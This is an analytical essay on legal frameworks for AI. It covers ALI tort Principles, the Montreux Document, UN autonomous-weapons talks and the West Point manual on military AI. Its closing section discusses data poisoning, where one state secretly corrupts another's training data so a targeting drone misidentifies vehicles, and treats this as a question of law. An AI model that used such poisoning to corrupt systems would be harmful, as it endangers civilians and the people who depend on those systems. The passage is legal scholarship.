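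Geistfeld described the project's origins in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a podcast interview. After the release of ChatGPT, the RAND Corporation and Carnegie hosted a conference in Palo Alto, where Geistfeld and other tort lawyers told people from the industry that they were already liable for harm their systems caused. Some had assumed that no law would apply until Congress passed one. They wanted to know more precisely what the law required of them, and Geistfeld wrote the project proposal with help from Carnegie and some people in the industry.

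The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists about 60 Advisers, including judges, professors, plaintiffs' lawyers, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Another Adviser is Laura Foggan, who pressed the insurers' objections to the insurance Restatement. One of that Restatement's Reporters, Tom Baker, and one of its critics, Christopher Appel, have joined the wider group of members who comment on drafts. Including the old opponents is sensible, although the insurance dispute shows that taking part in a project does not stop an industry from going to the legislatures later.

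The ALI chose to write Principles rather than a Restatement because, as Geistfeld put it, there is "very little law at this point to restate". The first lawsuits over generative AI mostly concerned copyright and privacy, which the project leaves out, so the Reporters are working in the areas with the fewest decided cases. They can still apply a great deal of general tort law. The finished text will look like a Restatement, with rules and comments, but its notes will give reasoning where a Restatement would cite cases. Geistfeld describes the result as what existing law requires once adapted to the new technology, rather than a wish list.

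That description fits some parts better than others. The first planned principle is that the common law of torts applies to AI models and systems, which is existing law. Others will require a choice between reasonable readings, as with the electric scooter at the park gate. Readers can infer this from the label "Principles", as they could not from the label "Restatement" on the insurance project. But the label covers the whole text, so the notes will have to show which principles courts would accept without argument and which are the Reporters' own proposals. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) avoids this difficulty by making recommendations that either courts or legislatures could adopt.

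The American Law Institute (ALI) has not yet approved any part of the AI Principles. Its members had no AI text to vote on in May 2026, and their next annual meeting is in May 2027. The ALI scheduled a meeting for the Advisers to discuss a draft on 26 June 2026 and another on a new Preliminary Draft for 30 October. Only members and participants can read these drafts. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take "easily a decade", but hopes that courts will cite early drafts long before then. In its *Publications FAQ*, however, the ALI asks people not to cite drafts at the project's current stage.

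### A chatbot misses a cancer

Suppose a clinic's website has a chatbot that assesses photographs of moles. An AI laboratory built the underlying general model, and a health software company trained it further on labelled photographs, nearly all of white men. A Black woman sends in a picture, the chatbot replies that the mole is harmless, and eight months later a doctor finds that it is cancer. Geistfeld uses a similar example, a diagnostic model trained only on white men.

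#### Who was negligent?

One of the planned principles requires reasonable care from anyone who distributes, provides or releases an AI model or system. Geistfeld would divide this duty according to what each business could control. The laboratory chose the general training data, the health company chose the photographs, and the clinic could see how patients were using the chatbot. The health company is the obvious defendant here. It could have foreseen that the chatbot would do worse with patients who were missing from its data, which is enough even though it could not have predicted this particular wrong answer. The clinic may also be liable if it ignored signs of trouble.

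Existing law handles that part of the case well. The laboratory's duty to the woman is less clear, because it released a general model that thousands of businesses might adapt for purposes it never considered. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, an article summarised in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding such laboratories liable, because it is the broadest and most flexible claim available. Geistfeld adds that new laws in California and New York require the largest laboratories to disclose their safety measures, which would let a court compare one laboratory's care with another's. The Reporters have left the liability of users for a second round, so their work does not yet cover a doctor who used the chatbot and passed on its answer.

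#### Is the chatbot a product?

The woman's lawyers would probably also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. Courts have usually treated physical objects as products and advice as a service, whose provider is liable only if careless. The 1990s Restatement deliberately left the question of whether software is a product to future cases. In early lawsuits over social media, courts treated complaints about the content of information as service claims and complaints about how a platform delivered it as product claims. That distinction does not work for a chatbot, because information is all it produces.

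Geistfeld answers by asking why being tangible ever mattered. A manufacturer's safety decisions are built into a lawnmower, so a court can judge the lawnmower without examining how the manufacturer behaved. The same seems true of the mole checker, whose weakness with darker skin was built in before any patient used it. But not all information is like this, and the Advisers were lukewarm about the Reporters' first attempt to distinguish the two kinds. The Reporters had rewritten it by May 2026.

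Winning the argument might help the woman less than the words "strict liability" suggest. To prove a design defect under the 1990s Restatement, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative, such as training on more varied photographs, would have made the chatbot safer. She would need much the same evidence to prove negligence. The main gain is that she could also sue a business that had only resold the chatbot and had not been careless.

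A second article on The ALI Adviser, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, criticises the 1990s Restatement for effectively discarding section 402A's test of what consumers expect. Under the older test, the woman could argue that nobody expects a mole checker to label a cancer harmless. The company would reply that all cancer tests miss some cases and that patients know it.

#### How can she prove it?

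Nobody may be able to explain why the chatbot gave that answer, but Geistfeld thinks lawyers exaggerate this problem. When an AI agent does a person's job, courts could hold it to the standard of a reasonable person. They would then not need to know how it reached its answer, just as they don't need to know what a human defendant was thinking. In the woman's case, the court would ask what a careful nurse would have told her after seeing the same photograph. Her lawyers could also run hundreds of other photographs through the chatbot and count its mistakes, provided the company had kept the same version.

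Geistfeld offered the human standard only as a first approximation, and mainly for agents that deal with people online. His example came from financial services, although the American Law Institute's project does not yet cover purely financial losses. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability Project* describes AI mistakes as generally different from human ones, which is a reason for caution about that standard. An AI mole checker might find many cancers that nurses miss and still miss one that any nurse would catch. Under negligence law, a court would normally judge the single answer, as it would a nurse's, whereas under product law it would judge the design across all its users. Whether the checker is treated as a product or a service may therefore decide the case, even though the evidence is similar.

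Where an AI system's inner workings do matter, Geistfeld expects strict liability to be necessary in limited areas. Many tort scholars would go further and make commercial AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also summarised on The ALI Adviser, objects that these scholars ignore how much this would add to the cost of compensating people through insurance.

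Even if the company was negligent, the woman must show that its negligence caused her harm. Civil courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. Suppose tests show that, of every 10 cancers the chatbot misses in patients like her, a properly trained version would have caught 6. The chance that poor training caused the miss in her case is then 60 percent, and she can win. If the better version would have caught only 4, the chance is 40 percent and she would lose. So would every other patient in the group, although the company's negligence caused 4 of every 10 missed cancers. She would also have to show that finding the cancer eight months earlier would have made a difference.

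Courts have struggled with similar probabilities in cases about drugs, toxic chemicals and late cancer treatment. Geistfeld points out that if no victim can prove causation, the duty to take care is empty, and that a right without a remedy raises problems under several state constitutions. But he does not want to excuse claimants from proving their case merely because it is hard. He expects causation to be among the most contentious parts of the project, and as of May 2026 the Reporters had not examined it in depth.

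## Restatements written by governments

American judges adopt sentences from American Law Institute texts, but international courts seldom get the chance to do the same with a military manual. Some governments have therefore written down the existing law themselves, which gives the text more weight but requires them to agree with one another first.

### The Montreux Document

In 2006, Switzerland and the ICRC began talks among governments about private military and security companies, on the assumption that existing law already covered the companies and governments needed reminding of it. In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a private company protecting American diplomats in Iraq, shot dead 17 civilians at a Baghdad traffic circle, and many people concluded that such companies worked in a legal vacuum. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and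 Afghanistan, agreed on a text in Montreux, Switzerland.

The first part of the Montreux Document contains 27 statements of existing legal obligations, sorted mainly by whether a state hires a private military or security company, hosts its operations or is its home country. The second part lists 73 good practices that are not binding. For example, under the first part, a government that hires a company to help run a prisoner-of-war camp may not make a contractor the officer responsible for the camp, because the Geneva Conventions reserve that post for a member of its own armed forces. Under the second part, it would be good practice for the government to check the company's past conduct, require training in international humanitarian law and put both conditions into the contract.

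The states declared in the preface that the Document was not binding and did not add to or reduce their existing duties. Its two parts also solve a problem the San Remo experts left open, because an official can see at once which sentences the governments regard as law.

Almost 60 states now support the Document, along with the European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. There is less evidence that it changed conduct. In 2013 Switzerland passed a law forbidding companies based there to take a direct part in fighting abroad. The law also required companies that provide security services abroad to sign an industry code of conduct that built on the Document. The US State Department made membership of the body overseeing that code a condition for its main protection contracts. These are real changes, but both countries were among the Document's original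 backers. A review by DCAF, a Geneva centre on the governance of security forces, found that after five years supporting states still had gaps in licensing, monitoring and prosecuting the companies.

Russia never endorsed the Montreux Document, and the Wagner Group, a Russian company, went on to fight in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. A UN working group on mercenaries drafted a binding convention in 2010, but governments did not adopt it. The convention would probably not have stopped Wagner either, because Russia could have declined to join.

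### Three texts on military AI

The US State Department proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most of NATO but not China or Russia. They affirm that military use of AI must comply with international law, and in war with IHL in particular. The rest of the declaration lists measures that states should take, such as legal reviews, testing, user training and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. The February version also called for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this.

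The Declaration therefore mostly sets out good practice and restates very little law. Its advantage is that it defines AI broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns and making predictions. This definition covers AI decision-support systems that only recommend targets to an officer, which the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave out.

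According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey of American practice in the American Journal of International Law, the Declaration was part of a wider American policy of opposing a binding treaty and preferring statements that apply existing law. American officials argued that AI could make the use of force more precise and so help armies protect civilians.

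The UN General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons or military AI every year since 2023. That December, 152 states voted for a resolution affirming that international law, including international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against. A year later, 159 states backed a broader resolution on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. Only Russia and North Korea opposed it. In the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons.

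The General Assembly cannot make binding law for states, but the International Court of Justice has accepted that its resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*. The 2024 resolution is very strong evidence that states think an army using AI is still bound by law, but almost no evidence of what they think the law requires. The states that voted for it affirmed that international law applies to the matters it governs at every stage of a military AI system's life, which a government could accept whatever it thought about machines choosing targets.

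The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023, and Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The Commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025, treats existing international law as the foundation for governing military AI and recommends ways to put it into practice. It also urges states to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. Although the report has official sponsors, the commissioners were not government delegates, and, as with an expert manual, no state has to accept their conclusions.

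### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, its members are delegates who speak for their governments. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

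In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The first is that IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including lethal autonomous ones. The second is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The states also agreed not to describe these technologies in human terms when making policy, a habit Johansen had criticized. The principles were easy to accept because no state had argued for holding machines accountable, and they left open the main dispute, which was over how much a person must do before a weapon fires.

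Austria, Brazil and Chile had already proposed negotiating a treaty in 2018. In May 2023 the United States and six allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, offered an alternative set of draft articles on prohibited weapons, distinction, proportionality, precautions and accountability. The sponsors collected conclusions the group had already accepted and aimed to "clarify the requirements imposed by existing IHL", so the articles were in effect a restatement by seven governments. The group adopted neither these articles nor the rival proposals and settled for four sets of non-binding conclusions.

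Later that year the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), let the group continue without deciding whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and drafted a "rolling text", which it kept revising. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a collection by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, includes versions from November 2024 to September 2025.

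#### What the rolling text restates and what it adds

The version of 18 December 2025 from the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has five parts, called boxes. Box I describes such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person set the target's parameters in advance. The tank-hunting drone that is only "highly automated" under the Oslo Manual is therefore autonomous under Box I.

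Box II contains general law. The delegates wrote that IHL governs all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future", a phrase the International Court of Justice used in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. They also included a version of the Martens Clause.

The plainest restatement, in Box III, is that "LAWS may only be used in accordance with IHL". A state that signed this sentence would take on no new duties. Box III also lists measures that "states should ensure". One is that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission.

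Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy tanks in a valley. In flight, the software learns that fuel lorries usually accompany the tanks and starts attacking lorries too. If the lorries belong to the enemy army, they are lawful targets, and no existing rule forbids a weapon from changing its own target list. Under the rolling text, the army should still have prevented the change. This precaution is sensible, because the software might next learn to attack something civilian, but it is new, and the delegates' use of the word "should" indicates that they knew this.

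Other passages are harder to classify. Under one, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or stockpiling autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. IHL mainly regulates the use of weapons, and bans on making and keeping them usually come from disarmament treaties, so this passage goes beyond IHL despite its mandatory wording. Another would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out attacks on enemy soldiers, which IHL permits. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the delegates may have meant "military objectives", a term that covers soldiers as well as objects.

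The most disputed passage concerns human involvement. The Oslo experts had found no specific requirement in the law for a person in or on the loop. Under the rolling text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. The phrase combines "human judgement", the Pentagon's preferred term, with "human control", which the ICRC and most campaigners use. "Context-appropriate" leaves open how much of either a commander must exercise, and "is needed" could mean a legal duty or just a practical necessity.

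The chair moved this passage from Box II, where it appeared in an earlier version, to Box III because, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records, Box II was for existing IHL obligations and Box III for those specific to autonomous weapons. A reader who knows this can infer that governments were not ready to call human control existing law, but the text alone doesn't support that inference because Box III also includes the old ban on attacking civilians. The Montreux Document avoided this confusion by keeping law and good practice in separate parts.

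Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the text had no explicit ban on systems lacking human control. It also criticised the deletion of a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people using it. The December version requires only that they can adequately anticipate and control the effects. This is closer to existing law, which requires a commander to estimate the expected harm to civilians but has never required them to explain how a weapon works internally. The change may determine whether an army can use an AI system whose makers cannot fully explain its decisions.

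Box IV lists measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". They include testing weapons in realistic conditions, reducing automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily), and reviewing significant changes to a weapon's targeting functions, a point the Oslo experts had missed. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group, the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked the delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" because it wanted these measures to become law.

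The first item on the list, the legal review of new weapons, is already law for most states because Additional Protocol I requires it of its parties. The Oslo Manual keeps "must" for those states, but the government delegates used "should" for all states, and so described the duties of most states as weaker than they are. They probably did so because the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, could have blocked a stronger word.

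#### September and November 2026

In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". A year later more than 70 countries held that view. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, was less hopeful in March 2026, when ThePrint reported that he expected governments to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument.

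The group agreed on its final report on 5 September 2026. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

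The decision fell to the Convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General also wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that IHL already governed the weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Lex International, a Geneva organisation that campaigns for a treaty, also named India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

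*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International and openly takes a side, but other reports describe the same outcome. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the seven-state proposal in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. A new sentence suggested that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

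The argument had become about whether governments should write a restatement or new law. A binding restatement would still have had some value, because it would have committed every party to one agreed reading and turned targeting rules that bind the United States only as custom into treaty obligations.

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the draft no longer included either. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and to decide afterwards whether it would be binding.

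Russia argued that existing law settled the matter. If that were true, a government would lose little by writing the law down. Russia's refusal suggests that it either expects disagreement about what the law requires or wants to keep its freedom to act. A more charitable explanation is that its delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Her verdict is fair compared with the old mandate, since the group must now draft an instrument instead of elements for one. But the veto that removed "negotiate" will still be available when the parties decide on the instrument's legal form, and Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

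### What governments gain and lose

A text agreed by governments has a legal authority that an expert text lacks. If all the parties to a treaty agree on how to read it, international law requires later interpreters to take that agreement into account. Even a non-binding text is evidence of what the states supporting it believe the law to be. The states that endorsed the Montreux Document, for example, cannot easily claim later that private military contractors work outside the law, but any state can still make an argument that a majority of the Tallinn experts rejected.

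Governments can write such texts faster than experts when they leave out their opponents. Montreux took about two years, and the Political Declaration went from proposal to revised text in nine months, while the San Remo experts needed seven years and the Harvard group six. But both government projects drew their support from willing governments, and a text's authority depends on who accepts it. The UN talks include the states that most need persuading, and they will be in their fifteenth year when the new mandate ends.

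The practical measures in the rolling text are quite specific. Commanders should limit how long a weapon operates, where, against what and how many times it may attack. These limits would help an officer more than much of the Oslo Manual, but the delegates became vague where they disagreed about the law. The Oslo experts and Johansen give conflicting answers on whether an autonomous weapon may patrol a town for a week and judge the risk to civilians itself. On that question, the rolling text offers only "context-appropriate" control.

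Candour is the main thing lost when governments rather than experts write a restatement. Unlike the Tallinn Manual, the rolling text has no commentary and does not record majority and minority views. Delegates who cannot agree on a sentence usually weaken or remove it, and the final text does not show the change. Governments do explain their separate views in working papers and speeches, but a military lawyer would have to collect these from more than a decade of meetings.

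The passage on legal reviews shows how this can do harm. A government could have dismissed a mistaken "should" from an expert group as the opinion of some professors. But if the wording survives into the instrument due in 2028, a state that has skipped a review that its treaty requires will be able to cite a sentence that all 128 parties accepted.

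## The Lieber Manual on AI in warfare

A group of lawyers at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, expects to publish the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, an account of existing law, around the end of 2028. Governments that met in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves until the end of that year to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manuals, leads the work on the manual with Professor Sean Watts. On the Lieber Institute's web page about the project, the organisers promise commanders and legal advisers a "reliable practitioners' guide". Some partners call the book the West Point Manual.

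Before the project began, three specialists in the law of war, Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman, had proposed a manual on autonomous weapons, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, had urged the United States to lead the drafting. The three had also considered a treaty but preferred a manual, partly because the work would "surface disagreements that require resolution".

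### How the drafters work

The directors and drafters first met on 15 January 2025. The managing director is Klaudia Klonowska, whose Amsterdam thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), is about AI decision-support systems and IHL. The project's news lists nine partner institutions, including the universities of Reading and Oxford, the Netherlands Defence Academy and the National University of Singapore. Five of the nine are American, and three of those belong to the armed forces.

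Unlike the Tallinn experts, the West Point team collects material from workshops that its partners and other institutions organise around the world. Brigham Young University held one on military operations that are not attacks, the Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held one on cyber operations, and the US Naval War College ran a drafting workshop on the law of the sea. In spring 2026 experts discussed state responsibility at one meeting and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials at another. The Strauss Center in Texas brought in AI companies.

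This method reaches more kinds of specialist than a closed group could, but it makes it harder to tell who is responsible for the text, because a lawyer who speaks at a workshop has not agreed to anything in the manual. The institute's page does not specify whether the drafters will adopt rules by consensus, as at Tallinn, or through an editorial board, as for the Woomera Manual.

Watts described the later steps at a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, according to *AI Manual Workshop*, a report by the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law. Subject specialists contribute first, and editors review the drafts. A "red team" then attacks the text to find its weak points, and the directors plan to consult outside experts and governments afterwards. No earlier manual of this kind seems to have had a formal red team. Its value will depend on who its members are, because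 reviewers who share the drafters' training are likely to miss the same things.

The institute expects the project to "extend into 2027", while the Centre for International Law's *CIL Contributes to New West Point Manual on International Law* gives 2028 as the publication date. Both may be right if the drafters finish in 2027 and publication takes another year.

The drafters follow what the Singapore report calls an "orthodox approach". They accept only the sources of law listed in Article 38 of the International Court of Justice's statute, and aim to clarify existing law without making new law. Watts added that they want to record the range of reasonable legal views without promoting one.

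The team first concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons and then added other military AI, including decision-support systems. This was sensible, because armies already use such software in war and the UN talks leave it out.

The drafters must also deal with many official "principles" on military AI, from the Pentagon, NATO, Britain and others, which mix law with good practice. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares these principles with existing rules. Britain's principle of "human-centricity", for example, requires officials to identify everyone an AI system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the impact on them. IHL requires an army to assess the harm it may do to civilians, but Liivoja finds that the British principle goes well beyond that. A manual that presented the principle as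 a binding rule would therefore be making new law.

The CCDCOE, the Estonian centre behind the Tallinn Manuals, is preparing a collection of chapters on a similar subject, AI and cyber operations in armed conflict. Its editors introduced the book in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026). The contributors sign their own chapters, so they don't have to agree on a rule.

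### Checking a target that software recommends

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. It makes no exception for targets suggested by a computer, so the manual can apply this duty to the use of decision-support systems without controversy. The difficulty is the word "feasible", which Britain and several other states take to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances.

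In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), Russell Buchan, a law professor at Reading and a former fellow of the Lieber Institute, describes Israeli systems that journalists have reported on. One, Lavender, combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Another, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. Analysts examine the suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose among them, and other officers decide when and how to attack.

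Several people therefore stand between the software and the bomb, but their presence alone does not show how carefully anyone looked. In an invented example, software recommends 100 targets a day, of which 90 are lawful and 10 are mistakes, such as a plumber who bought a fighter's old phone. One officer has a minute to check each target. A one-minute check catches half of the mistakes, a ten-minute check would catch nine out of ten, and the officer never rejects a lawful target.

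| Check on each target (invented figures) | Officer time per day | Targets approved | Mistakes among them | Mistakes in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 10 | 300 |
| One minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 95 | 5 | 150 |
| Ten minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 91 | 1 | 30 |

The longer check would take three officers less than six hours each. A headquarters that can spare three officers has hardly done "everything feasible" if it assigns only one of them for under two hours. A small unit under fire, using the same software, may have done all it could in a minute. An officer who approved every recommendation without reading it would still be right nine times out of ten, which would encourage the habit.

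Both sides of the public argument can also quote true figures. Suppose that analysts without software used to find ten targets a day and got nine right, so one in ten was a mistake. With software and a one-minute check, about one in nineteen is a mistake, but the army makes five mistakes a day instead of one. Article 57 applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on the total, so it does not settle which figure matters.

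The minute in the example covers only identification, and the commander must still judge proportionality.

Lawyers read the duty to verify in at least three ways. Buchan stresses that what is feasible depends on the situation, and that the commander on the spot is often the best judge of it. At the Singapore workshop, Pisal Chanty took a similar view of the law, arguing that the existing rules on precautions and weapons reviews are sufficient for decision-support systems. Chanty thought the problem lay in practice, where officers have too little time and too readily trust software that nobody can explain. Chanty proposed testing, audits and tighter restrictions in places full of civilians.

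Others think that speed threatens the duty itself. Witnesses at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI may find targets faster than people can confirm them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Gaurav Keerthi, who has worked in military cyber operations, made much the same point in Singapore. The ICRC says in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians. For people who share these worries, approval by any number of officers is not a real check if those officers could not have caught a mistake.

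A third group moves much of the checking to an earlier stage. Yang (2025), writing mainly about autonomous weapons in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, suggests that planners limit where and for how long a system operates and what payload it carries, and that they keep a link through which a person can intervene. One post on Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's blog, goes further and treats human approval of every strike as effectively ended by the war in Ukraine, although commanders remain responsible for their operations.

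This approach makes the most sense for a drone over an empty desert. It is much weaker for a list of named people in a city, because test results show how often the software is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular person. If the army knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and has the staff to check for errors, the wording of Article 57 requires it to check.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI will make the vaguer parts of targeting law more mechanical and objective. In the example, a court could ask an army that had measured its error rate why it accepted five mistakes a day when one was achievable. Nobody could have asked a commander relying on instinct such a precise question.

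As with the electric scooter at the park gate, the rule clearly exists and reasonable people differ over its reach. The manual can properly state that the duty applies, that approving a target unread does not satisfy it, and that an army's staffing choices help determine what was feasible. It cannot set a number of minutes for review or an acceptable error rate, because governments have never agreed on one. There will also be little practice to draw on. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) was still proposing questions for American lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about its safeguards.

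### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and denies that the article is customary law. Israel also reviews its weapons and praises the practice, but does not call it a legal duty for states outside the Protocol.

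Buchan finds a partial substitute for Article 36 in the duty to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, which binds every state. This duty implies a review before an army fields a weapon. Unlike Article 36, it does not require reviews to begin with the first study of a weapon or to cover all of international law. That seems a fair reading, though it is inferred from a very general sentence.

#### Software that only recommends

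Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support systems need an Article 36 review. These systems are not weapons, but Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which by one common definition are equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. By that definition, Buchan would include Lavender and the Gospel because they help choose targets, but would exclude software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Klonowska argued in 2020 that decision-support systems need a review at least as "methods" of warfare.

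The Pentagon reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the practice of the manual's host country does not support its managing director's position. The drafters should present both the position and the practice. Buchan's reading is the better one for parties to the Protocol, because "means" would add very little to "weapon" if it did not include equipment of this kind.

#### When a changed weapon is a new one

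Machine learning adds a difficulty because the system an army fields may differ from the one its lawyers approved. Buchan sees no duty of continuous review, but a state must review a weapon again after a material change to the weapon or a change in the state's own obligations under international law. Software that defends an army's own network would need a new review if engineers altered it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, while a drone that had only been made lighter would not.

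Australia's official guide requires review of autonomous weapons throughout their service. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, whose work Buchan cites, also favour review throughout a weapon's life. At the Singapore workshop, Anviksha Pachori said the traditional review is insufficient for systems that change after deployment and that engineers should build IHL into the design. Jonathan Kwik, a member of the manual's drafting team, said lawyers must examine training data and system design as well as the moment of attack. According to Yang, it is unsettled whether a review must cover later versions, the software and the training data.

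The two main positions are close, as a hypothetical case shows. A drone that hunts tanks updates its software every night with the day's images. No single update changes much, but after six months the drone has begun to attack some farm machinery. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous day's will never find a material change, but the change is obvious in a comparison with the version the lawyers approved. The approved version must be the right baseline, since otherwise an army could replace a lawful weapon with an unlawful one in small steps. But somebody must keep testing the drone to notice the change, so Buchan's rule requires much of what Australia's does.

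Reviewers also face problems that legal tests cannot solve. A system may perform well for reasons its makers cannot explain, or fail in surroundings its training data did not include. An enemy may disguise a school bus so that the software takes it for a military vehicle. Buchan suggests attaching conditions to a system's use. If tests show that an armed robot vehicle can tell soldiers from civilians only at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, the reviewer can tell commanders to use it only in those conditions.

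Weapons reviews are harder for countries that buy their AI abroad. Under the ICRC's guide to these reviews, a purchasing state must do its own rather than rely on the seller's. A manual can restate this duty, but a state still needs engineers to carry it out. Colonel Bagus Jatmiko told the Singapore workshop that many Southeast Asian states cannot fully examine imported systems, and that software trained elsewhere may misidentify the region's ships and people.

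Parties to the Protocol have a settled legal duty to review new AI weapons, and the manual can restate it. The word "new" could be read to include or exclude a weapon that has changed through learning. The UN delegates treated the review of significant changes as a recommended measure, not an existing obligation, so the drafters should hesitate to present it as more than a well-argued preference.

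### Poisoning training data

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data an AI system learns from so that the finished system malfunctions. Suppose country A secretly alters photographs that country B is using to train a drone to recognise vehicles. If the two countries are at war, IHL applies. If they are at peace and go to war two years later, it is much harder to say which rules A had to follow when it altered the photographs.

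The main rules in wartime are familiar. Samuel White of the National University of Singapore writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoning may be an attack if A reasonably expects it to cause injury or damage, even if the harm comes later. If A expects no such harm, the answer depends on whether loss of function counts as damage and whether data is an object, questions that divided the Tallinn experts. In Singapore, Thanapat Chatinakrob argued that data should have the same protection as physical infrastructure when it does the same job. B's photographs would be a military objective under that test, but many datasets serve both armies and civilians. White warns that corrupted data may spread into civilian systems and that engineers may never be able to remove it completely.

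If B's drone then mistakes a bus for a tank and fires, both countries contributed to the deaths, B by launching the weapon and A by causing the mistake. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik proposes a foreseeable-harm test for deciding when an attacker's legal responsibility should pass to whoever deceived the system. Under this test, A would have to take precautions if it could foresee that its changes would make the drone target buses. If A had only taught the drone to overlook A's tanks, B would remain the attacker. The test is attractive because it follows how the law treats other causes of harm, but no state is known to have adopted it.

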